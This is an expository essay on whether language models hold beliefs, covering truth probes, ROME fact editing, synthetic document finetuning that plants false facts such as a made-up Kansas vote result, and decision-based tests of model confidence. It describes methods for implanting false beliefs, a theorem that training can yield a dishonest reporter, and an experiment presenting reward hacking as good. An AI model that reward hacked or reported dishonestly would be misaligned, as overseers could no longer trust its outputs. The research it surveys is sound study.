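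The proof simplifies by assuming that the engineers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that every question is about the value of one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. Friedl and colleagues represent the system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, without choosing between theories of belief. They therefore assume that it has beliefs and ask whether training can make it report them. When the expert makes no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that the procedure may produce a dishonest system, not that it probably will. Real training might favour one of the two systems, perhaps because it is simpler, which would violate the assumption of indifference.

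Training that used the model's internal states would also fall outside the theorem, and the researchers suggest this as future work. But a truth probe could have the same problem. If the expert's labels are all correct, a direction that represents "this code is correct" fits them no better than one that represents "the expert would call this code correct". Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but the expert's opinions also satisfy its consistency condition, since she wouldn't call the same code both correct and incorrect.

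Friedman and Duede recommend watching the system in more varied situations, which would help wherever someone can check its answers. For example, a more skilled programmer could plant bugs that the original expert would miss. This would extend the range of cases we can check, but there will still be bugs that no available expert can find.

### Storage without use, and use without a single store

A probe can succeed by reading information that does not affect what the model does. Suppose the activations in one layer distinguish true statements from false ones, but no later layer uses the difference. The probe would be accurate, and perhaps coherent and uniform, yet the model would write the same text if someone erased the distinction. Neither a representationalist nor a dispositionalist would count this information as a belief. Friedman and Duede suggest that one of the two truth directions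 that Bürger and colleagues found might be unused in this way, or might matter only in a small range of cases.

Conversely, a model could behave consistently without any single stored representation that explains its behaviour. GPT-4 might use one set of activations to reject the claim that Nice is the capital of France, and a different set to send a tourist away from Paris. Marks and Tegmark consider a related hypothesis, that models represent the truth of various types of statement without having one feature for truth in general. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model which tracked the truth in this piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. A dispositionalist would simply say that it had beliefs. A representationalist could still say that the model had several representations of the same fact, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say of people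 with fragmented beliefs.

Experiments can only partly distinguish between these possibilities. If a researcher erases the information a probe detects and the model's behaviour changes, the model was probably using something there, though the erasure may have damaged other information. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may never have used that information, or it may have another copy.

The difference matters in practice to an engineer who wants to correct a model's false belief. If everything the model does on a topic depends on one stored item, changing that item should correct all of it. Otherwise, she may correct the model's answer to the direct question while it still gives tourists the old advice.

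## False facts put into a model on purpose

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single stored fact by altering weights in one layer of a model. ROME works just as well for inserting a falsehood, which can be more informative. Thousands of training texts state that Paris is the capital of France, and a model's answers to related questions may come from other texts. If the model repeats a claim that an experimenter made up, she knows where the claim came from and can trace how far it spreads. Because she also knows the claim is false, she can study how firmly the model holds it without confusing that with whether the model is right.

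### Rewriting one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) illustrates ROME with an edit that makes a model name England, not France, as the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president. When the network processes Macron's name, a certain layer contains a list of activations that ROME treats as a key, *k*. A grid of weights in that layer, *W*, turns the key into another list, the value, which helps later layers produce "France". ROME calculates a value *v* that would lead to "England" instead, and adds a small correction Δ to the weights so that

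(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

The simplest correction that does this changes the value of every other key in proportion to its overlap with *k*. A key that doesn't overlap with Macron's keeps its old value, and one that overlaps by half moves by half the difference between Macron's old and new values. ROME is more elaborate, but this simple correction shows why an edit can be so narrow. A question that starts from England instead of Macron gives the network a different key, so the edit may not affect the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, noting that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

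### A new brother for Prince

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what else changes after an edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a fictitious brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows five questions and how often GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered each type of question correctly after an edit with ROME.

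| Question | Answer that fits the edit | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | They include Nicholas | At least 86.8 |
| Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | They include Prince | 26.5 |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Nicholas's profession is now among them | 37.9 |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | They include Nicholas, since Prince founded it | 37.7 |
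| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before | 37.6 |

These percentages are averages over many edits, counting only those that had succeeded on the direct question. The model did well with Prince's full name but usually failed when a question required even one further step. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so in the last row, editing one fact usually stopped the model from answering correctly about an unrelated one. When they examined 200 of GPT-2's failures, the model had kept its old answer in only 27 per cent. In 31 per cent it avoided answering, with words like "unknown", and in the other 42 per cent it wrote something wrong or irrelevant.

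Larger models did better, but researchers were still working on the problem in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

After the edit, GPT-2 contains something that makes it name Nicholas as Prince's brother, and the experimenters know exactly which weights they changed. But a dispositionalist has little reason to say that GPT-2 believes this, because it lacks most of the dispositions that would make up the belief. A representationalist should hesitate too, because she thinks a belief should be available for inference, and GPT-2 can use what was added for little except answering the question it was made for.

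Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and instead started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Averaged over their tests, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on one model and by 29 on another. So the models drew the consequences of a new fact better when asked to imagine it than when it was written into their weights. Drawing the right consequences can't be enough for belief, because people also do it with things they only suppose.

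### Forty thousand documents about a vote

In August 2022, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model to produce the false claim that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, imitates how a model originally learns facts, through training on many different texts that mention them.

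They began with a few paragraphs describing a world in which the amendment passed. In this world, turnout was unexpectedly high in rural counties, and the result triggered a ban on abortion after six weeks. A language model then listed types of document that might mention these events, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised about 40,000 such documents. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and a set for one fact cost around $80. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to predict the text of these documents and of 40,000 ordinary web pages.

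The researchers included the web pages in training because a model trained only on the documents tends to bring up its new fact in unrelated conversations. One such model had learned a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. When a user asked for help with the emotional side of a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman, the model gave a character a sister who had died of ALS and then cited the drug's trial results. The researchers further reduced these irrelevant mentions by starting every document with the same marker, which they did not train the model to produce. The model still learned what the documents said.

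They planted 24 facts in this way, usually one per model, and compared the results with two alternatives. One was a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. They used the most convincing of 20 prompts written by another model. The other was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because such methods are designed for short associations, like a country and its capital, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences. They also tried giving it many more versions of each sentence, but this didn't consistently help.

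### Three measures of depth

Slocum and colleagues call a planted belief deep to the extent that it behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They test whether the model uses the belief in inferences only distantly related to it, whether the belief survives scrutiny and challenge, and whether its internal representation resembles that of ordinary knowledge.

One planted fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test distant inferences from it, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe a commercial bakery's safety rules, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperatures they run at. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the planted fact or the truth, and the researchers left out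 responses it couldn't classify. Both the documents and the system prompts usually led models to reason from the planted fact, although this worked poorly for the most implausible facts in practical tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use the planted fact.

When the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the same few paragraphs, it answered direct questions about as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at distant inferences. Repetition seems to be enough to teach a model an answer, but a model learns to use a fact by training on documents that present it in many settings. The models also gave the planted answers when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the documents were in English.

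Facts planted by training on documents held up better under scrutiny than facts planted by a system prompt. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer with what it really believed. The model trained on the Kansas documents still said the amendment had passed, but the model that had only read about it in a system prompt said voters had defeated it. In another test, a second model argued against the planted fact over four turns of conversation. The trained model defended the result by pointing to the rural turnout, while the prompted model eventually apologised for a story that didn't make sense. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, changed its position while reasoning no more than about one time in ten, even when the researchers urged it to look for contradictions.

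They trained a probe on the models' activations for 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the planted facts. It mostly classified the planted version as true and the original version as false. They then tried a harder test on a smaller model, in which they had planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths. They looked for any single direction in the activations that separated true from false across these and 20 untouched subjects, always testing the probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. This probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all five about events after the model's original training ended and three of the five about events shortly before then.

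### Facts that contradict too much

Nine of the 24 falsehoods contradicted basic knowledge of the world. They included claims that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, that honeybees can break the sound barrier, and that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. Training on documents worked less well for these nine on all three measures, and needed more documents to work at all. For the more plausible falsehoods, a model typically began to adopt the planted version after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The probability that the model had assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question before this training partly predicted the outcome, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation across the 24 falsehoods on most of the tests.

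The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems and took it into account when estimating the chances of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. Schwitzgebel could say that the model partly believes the law, like the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would more naturally say that the model stores both this law and the older inverse-square law, and that a request for criticism retrieves the older one. If the second account is right, other prompts associated with checking or correcting should also retrieve the inverse-square law.

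Planting a false belief can also change unrelated beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports an experiment that used probes to measure whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet in 2025 would make it more confident that astronomy textbooks will be updated in 2026. In a model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs consistently shifted in the right direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. A model with 8 billion weights kept its unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones. Ripple effects are thus still a problem for training on documents, though a less severe one than for direct editing.

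### Playing along with a fiction

Training on 40,000 documents about the Kansas amendment may have only taught Llama to answer as if a story were true. A novelist can similarly work out what follows in a world she has invented, and answer questions about it, without believing any of it.

The distant inferences are weak evidence against this objection, because the novelist would make them too. Models given the false story in a system prompt also made them, but then dropped the story when challenged.

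Testing whether a model keeps to the story when challenged addresses the objection much more directly. People normally stop pretending when someone sincerely asks them what is true, or when carrying on would hurt somebody. Slocum and colleagues therefore told a model that had not been trained on a planted story to pretend the story was true. It pretended well on ordinary questions but poorly once they also told it to examine its own reasoning. They then put models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up the story far more readily than the model trained on documents when the story was a subtle technical falsehood or a false event set before the end of the model's original training.

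The researchers also trained a model to pretend that the false claims were true. In each training conversation, they listed the claims, said that they were false, and instructed the model to act as if they were true. When they removed this instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer made the claims. This result looks quite different from that of training a model on documents.

A related experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the least plausible beliefs but had little or no effect on the others, even though the models, when asked about the documents, could tell from the notice that they were false. It also made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, fictional or absent. These results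 count against pretence, since the model had the cues it needed to treat the documents as fiction and didn't. But they also suggest that the model wasn't weighing evidence when it acquired the claim. Someone who thinks that beliefs must be responsive to evidence from the start could reasonably refuse to call the result a belief.

The objector can reply that the model may still be playing along when challenged, in a pretence so thorough that no question would end it. A dispositionalist will answer that "playing along" no longer means anything if the model would say, infer and do the same things as a believer in every circumstance. A representationalist can still ask whether the model internally represents the claim as fictional, so the third measure matters to her.

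The ordinary probe doesn't help here, because it also classified the system prompts' claims as true, and the models given those prompts abandoned the claims under pressure. The stricter probe is more useful. Slocum and colleagues broke its direction down into simpler features and found that some respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent planted facts somewhat like hypotheticals. Others respond to whether something is normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have been detecting the documents' style rather than doubt about their content. Nora might likewise remember that she heard about the beer from a flatmate who exaggerates everything, and still believe that it is there.

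Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for doubt in another way. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to treat any new fact in a marked part of the prompt as something it already knew. The training documents were about many false facts, and each fact was placed in that part of the prompt before the document. They counted a response as a success only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

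They then translated activations from the model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model processed an answer. In the original model, these words were prominent when the answer relied on a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, they were no more prominent than for true facts. But the trained model abandoned the false facts when challenged more often than models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on documents about one fact each. A model can therefore show no internal sign of doubting a claim while holding it fairly weakly, and it could also be playing a role without representing the claim as false.

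Another of their results is evidence that training on documents about a single fact teaches more than pretence. They asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and some places they had invented were real or fictional. The models trained on one fact each had become worse at telling the difference, though their scores on standard tests of ability were about the same. To play along with a story, a model has to distinguish what is in the story from what is real, and this training seems to have blurred that distinction. The training also did more than add one belief to an otherwise unchanged model.

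### Consistent and false

Planted facts as plausible as the Kansas result come close to meeting Schwitzgebel's five conditions for belief*. The model states the fact when asked, relies on it in other work, seldom denies it even when asked to find the error, draws conclusions from it, and maintains it when challenged. The model often gives up the fact when a web search returns a detailed account of what really happened, but the fifth condition allows for new evidence. The original model was about as easily swayed by a false account from the same search, so it isn't a good judge of evidence. A dispositionalist who accepts that GPT-4 believes* Paris is the capital of France should therefore also accept that this model believes* the amendment passed.

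*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which describes a partial replication of earlier work with synthetic documents, argues that models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of tendencies that resemble belief. It identifies measurement as the central problem. This is a reason for researchers to say which tendencies they tested. The claim doesn't by itself set models apart from people, because a dispositionalist would say much the same about human beliefs.

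The doubt is stronger for claims that are less like isolated facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as good because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. If the model had fully accepted this, learning to cheat on such tasks might not have made it behave badly in other ways. But it did, even though the model was trained on more documents than Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. A model can apparently learn to repeat a view of its own conduct without that view shaping what it learns next.

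There is a good case, though, that the model holds a belief about the Kansas vote, and that belief is false. The model is consistent because the 40,000 documents agreed with one another, and documents reporting the amendment's defeat would have agreed just as well. Slocum and colleagues planted their 20 true facts with the same procedure as the false ones. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses similar documents to teach a model about the specification its developers want it to follow. The procedure doesn't depend on whether the documents are true, so the consistency it produces can't be a sign of truth.

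The failures with gravity and honeybees complicate this a little. Those claims were hard to plant because they conflicted with much of what the model had already learned, most of it true. Suppose that training turns 95 out of 100 truths into deep beliefs, along with 90 out of 100 plausible falsehoods and 30 out of 100 absurd ones. If a claim is equally likely to be a truth or an absurd falsehood, finding that the model believes it deeply raises the probability that it is true from 50 per cent to 95/125, or 76 per cent. If the alternative is a plausible falsehood, the probability rises only to 95/185, or about 51 per cent. A model's firm belief would then be some evidence that a basic claim about physics is true, but almost no evidence about which side won a vote in Kansas, because very little else that the model knows depends on the result.

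## Predicting a model's decisions from one degree of belief

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire explains them by some mixture of internal representations and dispositions to act. Their evidence for representations in language models includes Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

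They leave the question about action open. They think the way models play games suggests that the models make plans to reach goals, but they don't regard the data as decisive.

### Interpretationism as an experiment

If interpretationists are right, an observer who has worked out what a model believes should be able to predict what it will do, which an experiment can test. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two extremes in a blog post. The first is an agent whose response to one situation is no guide to its response to another, so it isn't useful to say that it has beliefs. The second is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so its choices follow from its degrees of belief and the value it gives to each outcome.

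Predictability alone isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly predictable, but an observer can predict its answers without attributing beliefs to it. An observer can also make any behaviour look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. If a model recommended kidney tests only for the healthiest patients, the observer could say it believes good health is a symptom of kidney disease. Wilder therefore sees no alternative to comparing the model with a rational agent. He cites the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must choose as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. Those probabilities can then be called its beliefs. People don't fully meet this standard either, so it is more useful to ask how close a model comes.

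### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a real patient's profile, including details such as age, weight and salt intake, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves among them. It had the information available to one ordinary player and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read the materials for a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

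Each case came with sixteen prompts, and the model always gave its reasoning before its answer. One prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1, another for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and another for the range that contained the probability. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance. The remaining twelve presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, a model might have to

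- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent,
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case was four times as costly as an unnecessary test, or
- accept or decline a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise.

These three prompts call for the same decision. If the probability of disease is *p* and the bet wins *r* points or loses one, its expected gain is *rp* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 4, that is 20 per cent. The same threshold applies to screening, which risks an unnecessary test with probability 1 − *p*, while not screening risks a mistake *r* times as bad with probability *p*. Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

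### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that all sixteen answers depend on it. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β·logit(*z*)

The left side is the logit of the probability that the model acts, for example by recommending screening. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The numbers α and β vary only with the prompt, and *z* varies only with the patient. The model's decision threshold is the value of *z* at which it is as likely to act as not, which occurs when logit(*z*) = −α/β.

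Suppose β is 2 and the threshold is one third. A probability of one third has odds of 0.5 and a logit of about −0.69, so α must be about 1.39. For a patient with *z* = 0.6, the odds are 1.5 and the logit is about 0.41. The right side of the formula is then 1.39 + 0.81 = 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model recommends screening 90 per cent of the time. For a patient with *z* = 0.2, the logit is about −1.39. The right side is then 1.39 − 2 × 1.39 = −1.39, so the model recommends screening 20 per cent of the time.

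The value of β determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold. The table shows the chance of acting for three values of β when the threshold is one third.

| Degree of belief *z* | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Weak models' decisions looked more like the left column, with a noisy connection to *z*. Stronger models' decisions came closer to the right column, where the model nearly always acts above the threshold and almost never below it.

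The formula alone doesn't fix the scale of *z*, since doubling every logit and halving every β would leave its predictions unchanged. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states for a case are scattered around *z*, so a *z* of 0.6 means the model would state 60 per cent on average.

### Why one number can fail

A single number could encode almost any behaviour if any rule could link it to the answers. For example, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a model whose answers to thirteen questions began yes, no, no, yes could be assigned a number beginning 0.1001, with one digit after the decimal point for each answer. Those digits would give every answer, even if the model had answered at random.

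Smolin and Wilder rule this out in two ways. They infer *z* from some of a model's answers and use it to predict others, which can't succeed if the answers are unrelated. They also require β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act. A model that screened patients at very low and very high risk but nobody in between might be easy to predict, but it would not be acting on a belief that the patient was ill.

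This is a strong restriction. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. If each decision had a perfectly sharp threshold, the answers would change from no to yes one at a time in a fixed order as *z* rose from 0 to 1, so only 14 patterns could occur. Real models have less sharp thresholds, so other patterns are possible, but the formula makes most of them unlikely.

Smolin and Wilder also relaxed the restriction in two ways. In one version, they let the link between *z* and the answers follow a rising curve of nearly any shape. In another, they gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. The second number might have represented, for instance, how frail a patient seemed apart from any kidney disease. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

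### How well the number predicted

For each model and domain, the researchers estimated α and β on four fifths of the cases and ran two tests on the rest. In one test, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. In the other, they inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the prediction ranks a patient the model screened above one it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed the models' ranking on an independent index of capability.

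A harder test used kinds of prompt or subject that the formula had not been fitted to. The researchers replaced the separate α and β for each prompt with a single pair, and used the threshold τ implied by the instructions:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

They could then fit the formula to thresholds and costs in two domains and use it to predict bets in the third. For the most capable models, concordance was still close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. These figures cover only decisions with a stated threshold, cost or bet, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. For example, the most capable models' decisions about patients and werewolves could be used to predict quite well which bets they would accept about survey experiments. For weaker models, the predictions lost much more accuracy when the domain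 changed.

An observer usually doesn't have sixteen answers to work with, so Smolin and Wilder checked how well the stated probability alone predicted a model's decisions. For the best models, it recovered over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. For weak models, it was a much poorer substitute.

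A model can rank patients consistently without following its instructions. If told to screen above 10 per cent, it might switch at 30 per cent and still put its patients in a perfectly consistent order. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared each model's fitted threshold with the instructed one. GPT-5.6 Terra came close under all three framings. Gemma 3 4B and the mid-sized Qwen3 32B did worse, and weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same action under another framing. That could be a framing error or something like a dislike of risk, and Smolin and Wilder don't say which. They suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

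The gap between weak and strong models may be larger than these results show. The researchers kept only cases in which they could read all sixteen answers. That was nearly every case for the strongest models, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B. If Llama was most erratic in the games they dropped, its scores make it look less erratic than it is.

The sixteen answers might agree only because each depends on the same patient profile. A model could react to the patient's age afresh in every prompt, with no belief connecting its answers. This is partly compatible with the model having a belief, since a belief about a patient's kidneys ought to depend on the patient's age. But if the shared profile fully explained the agreement, answers about one patient should agree equally well whether or not they followed from the same written reasoning. In a further experiment, they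 generally agreed better when they did.

The test also covers only a small part of what belief involves. All the questions about a case concern one event, so they don't test whether a model that thinks Jamie is a werewolf also stops trusting what Jamie says. The prompts supply most of the goals, which makes it easier to infer what the model believes but leaves open whether it wants anything apart from following instructions. *z* predicts only what the model will do, so accurate predictions don't show that the model's belief is true.

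### Bets on the wrong side

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion about seven earlier models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some small open ones. They asked each model how likely various future events were, then had it bet on the same events in a market.

The first test used a fair coin to check that the models understood the task. The market probability of heads was 25 per cent, and each model had $100. A gambler who wants the highest expected winnings should put all $100 on heads. One with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of her money equally, should bet about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet every time, and of the seven models only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

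The real questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and had opened after the models' training data ended. One asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The prompt emphasised betting in line with one's beliefs, but no model in any condition chose the side its own confidence favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

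The sides each model bet on when maximising winnings correlated at around 90 per cent with the sides it bet on under logarithmic utility. The models were therefore disposed to bet consistently, but their bets didn't match the confidence they had expressed.

One possible reason is that the market's probability appeared only in the betting prompt, and a sensible person might treat it as evidence and change her mind. Suppose Nora thinks an event is 70 per cent likely, sees that the market's probability is 40 per cent, and lowers her estimate to 50. She should still bet on the event, because 50 is more than 40, but she should bet less than she would have at 70. Learning from the market can therefore explain small bets. It can explain bets on the wrong side only if the model's estimate moves to the market's figure, where neither side is favourable, or beyond it.

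Or the models may have backed whichever outcome they thought more likely, regardless of the price. If Nora gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the market price implies 90, she should bet against it, even though she expects it to happen. A model that overlooked this would choose the same side under both kinds of utility, as these models mostly did. This mistake couldn't show up in the coin toss, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

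Pal and colleagues also asked the models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII approved for Christians. They gave the models a search tool, described it as reliable, and told them to use it only when unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low, whatever level of doubt it counts as "unsure". On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect consistency, most models scored above zero but well below 1, and Mistral and Llama scored about zero on some measures of confidence. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reactions were no more consistent with its confidence than those of the small open models.

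Capability didn't fully explain these differences. Across the experiments, the consistency between a model's confidence and its actions had an average correlation of 0.51 with its performance on the task, but only 0.17 with its calibration. (A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 70 per cent of the claims it gives a probability of 70 per cent are true.) Both figures are very uncertain because there were only seven models. Still, there's no reason to expect a close link between calibration and action, since a weather forecaster can give excellent probabilities of rain and ignore them when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

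Wang, Zhou and colleagues found much the same in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), where models could decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80 per cent. At 60 per cent, a model would lose one point on average. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high, and lost far more points than if they had acted on that confidence. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, this means the models' thresholds didn't move enough when the instructions changed.

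A model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it reflects the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's accuracy. If so, a stated probability might predict what the model will do next better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

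### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked what anyone could learn from a model's answers without assuming its preferences. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, which concerned heart disease, diabetes, feverish children and crying children. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and in a separate conversation diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

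If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision should contain no further information about it. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of illness for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses forty of them. Those forty should be ill no more often than the other sixty. If they are ill more often, something about the patients influenced the decision but not the stated probability.

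All sixteen combinations of model and task failed this test, but some only narrowly. Yamin and colleagues measured how much the error in predicting illness fell when they used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The average reduction was 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high effort, 5.1 for DeepSeek, 6.2 for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 15.2 for Llama. Heart disease was the hardest task, averaging 16.3 per cent across the models.

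A model could pass this test by stating probabilities at random and deciding at random, since neither would depend on the patient. The researchers therefore also tested whether decisions shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. With only two possible decisions, this means β must be positive. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly passed, and six were consistent with decisions that moved the right way or stayed the same. In the remaining combination, Llama's decisions about feverish children moved the wrong way.

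Yamin and colleagues prove that an outsider who makes no assumptions about the model's goals can test nothing beyond these two conditions. A model meets both if and only if its behaviour could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who really held the stated beliefs. "Roughly rational" covers agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, and a clever enough deceiver could also meet them.

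Failing this test is also weaker evidence against a single degree of belief than it seems, because imprecise reporting alone could cause it. Suppose a model's settled estimate is 20 per cent for one patient and 40 per cent for another, but its output is 30 per cent for both when it is asked for probabilities. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses only the second patient. If its settled estimates are at all accurate, its decisions will contain information that its stated probabilities lack, even though it has one degree of belief about each patient and nothing is concealed.

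Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this imprecision because it estimates *z* from many answers. When they repeated the check using *z* instead of a single stated probability, highly capable models had little information left over in their decisions, less than 5 per cent in relative terms. They used a different statistic from Yamin and colleagues, so the percentages aren't comparable. They also inferred *z* partly from the decisions themselves, which makes the check somewhat easier to pass. Still, the result suggests that noise accounts for at least some of the earlier failures.

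### Probabilities that don't fit together

A model's decisions can match its stated probabilities even if those probabilities contradict one another. Suppose a model estimates that half of patients with a certain profile exercise, and gives a 10 per cent risk of diabetes for those who do and 30 per cent for those who don't. The overall risk must then be 20 per cent. If the model gives 28 per cent when asked directly, its probabilities are incoherent, but its screening decisions might still match the 28 per cent figure. Yamin and colleagues also tested for this kind of incoherence, and found that the models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor. No model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

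The results depend partly on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Stronger models mostly kept to the rules within a single dialogue. This may be because their earlier answers are part of the input, so they can make the next answer fit. Consistency produced that way would be weaker evidence of a belief that existed before the conversation began.

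Bayes' theorem also constrains how degrees of belief should change with new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of having a disease. It also gives a test an 80 per cent chance of being positive for people who have the disease and a 20 per cent chance for those who don't. Among 1,000 such patients, 80 with the disease and 180 without it would test positive. After a positive result, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease should therefore be 80/260, or about 31 per cent.

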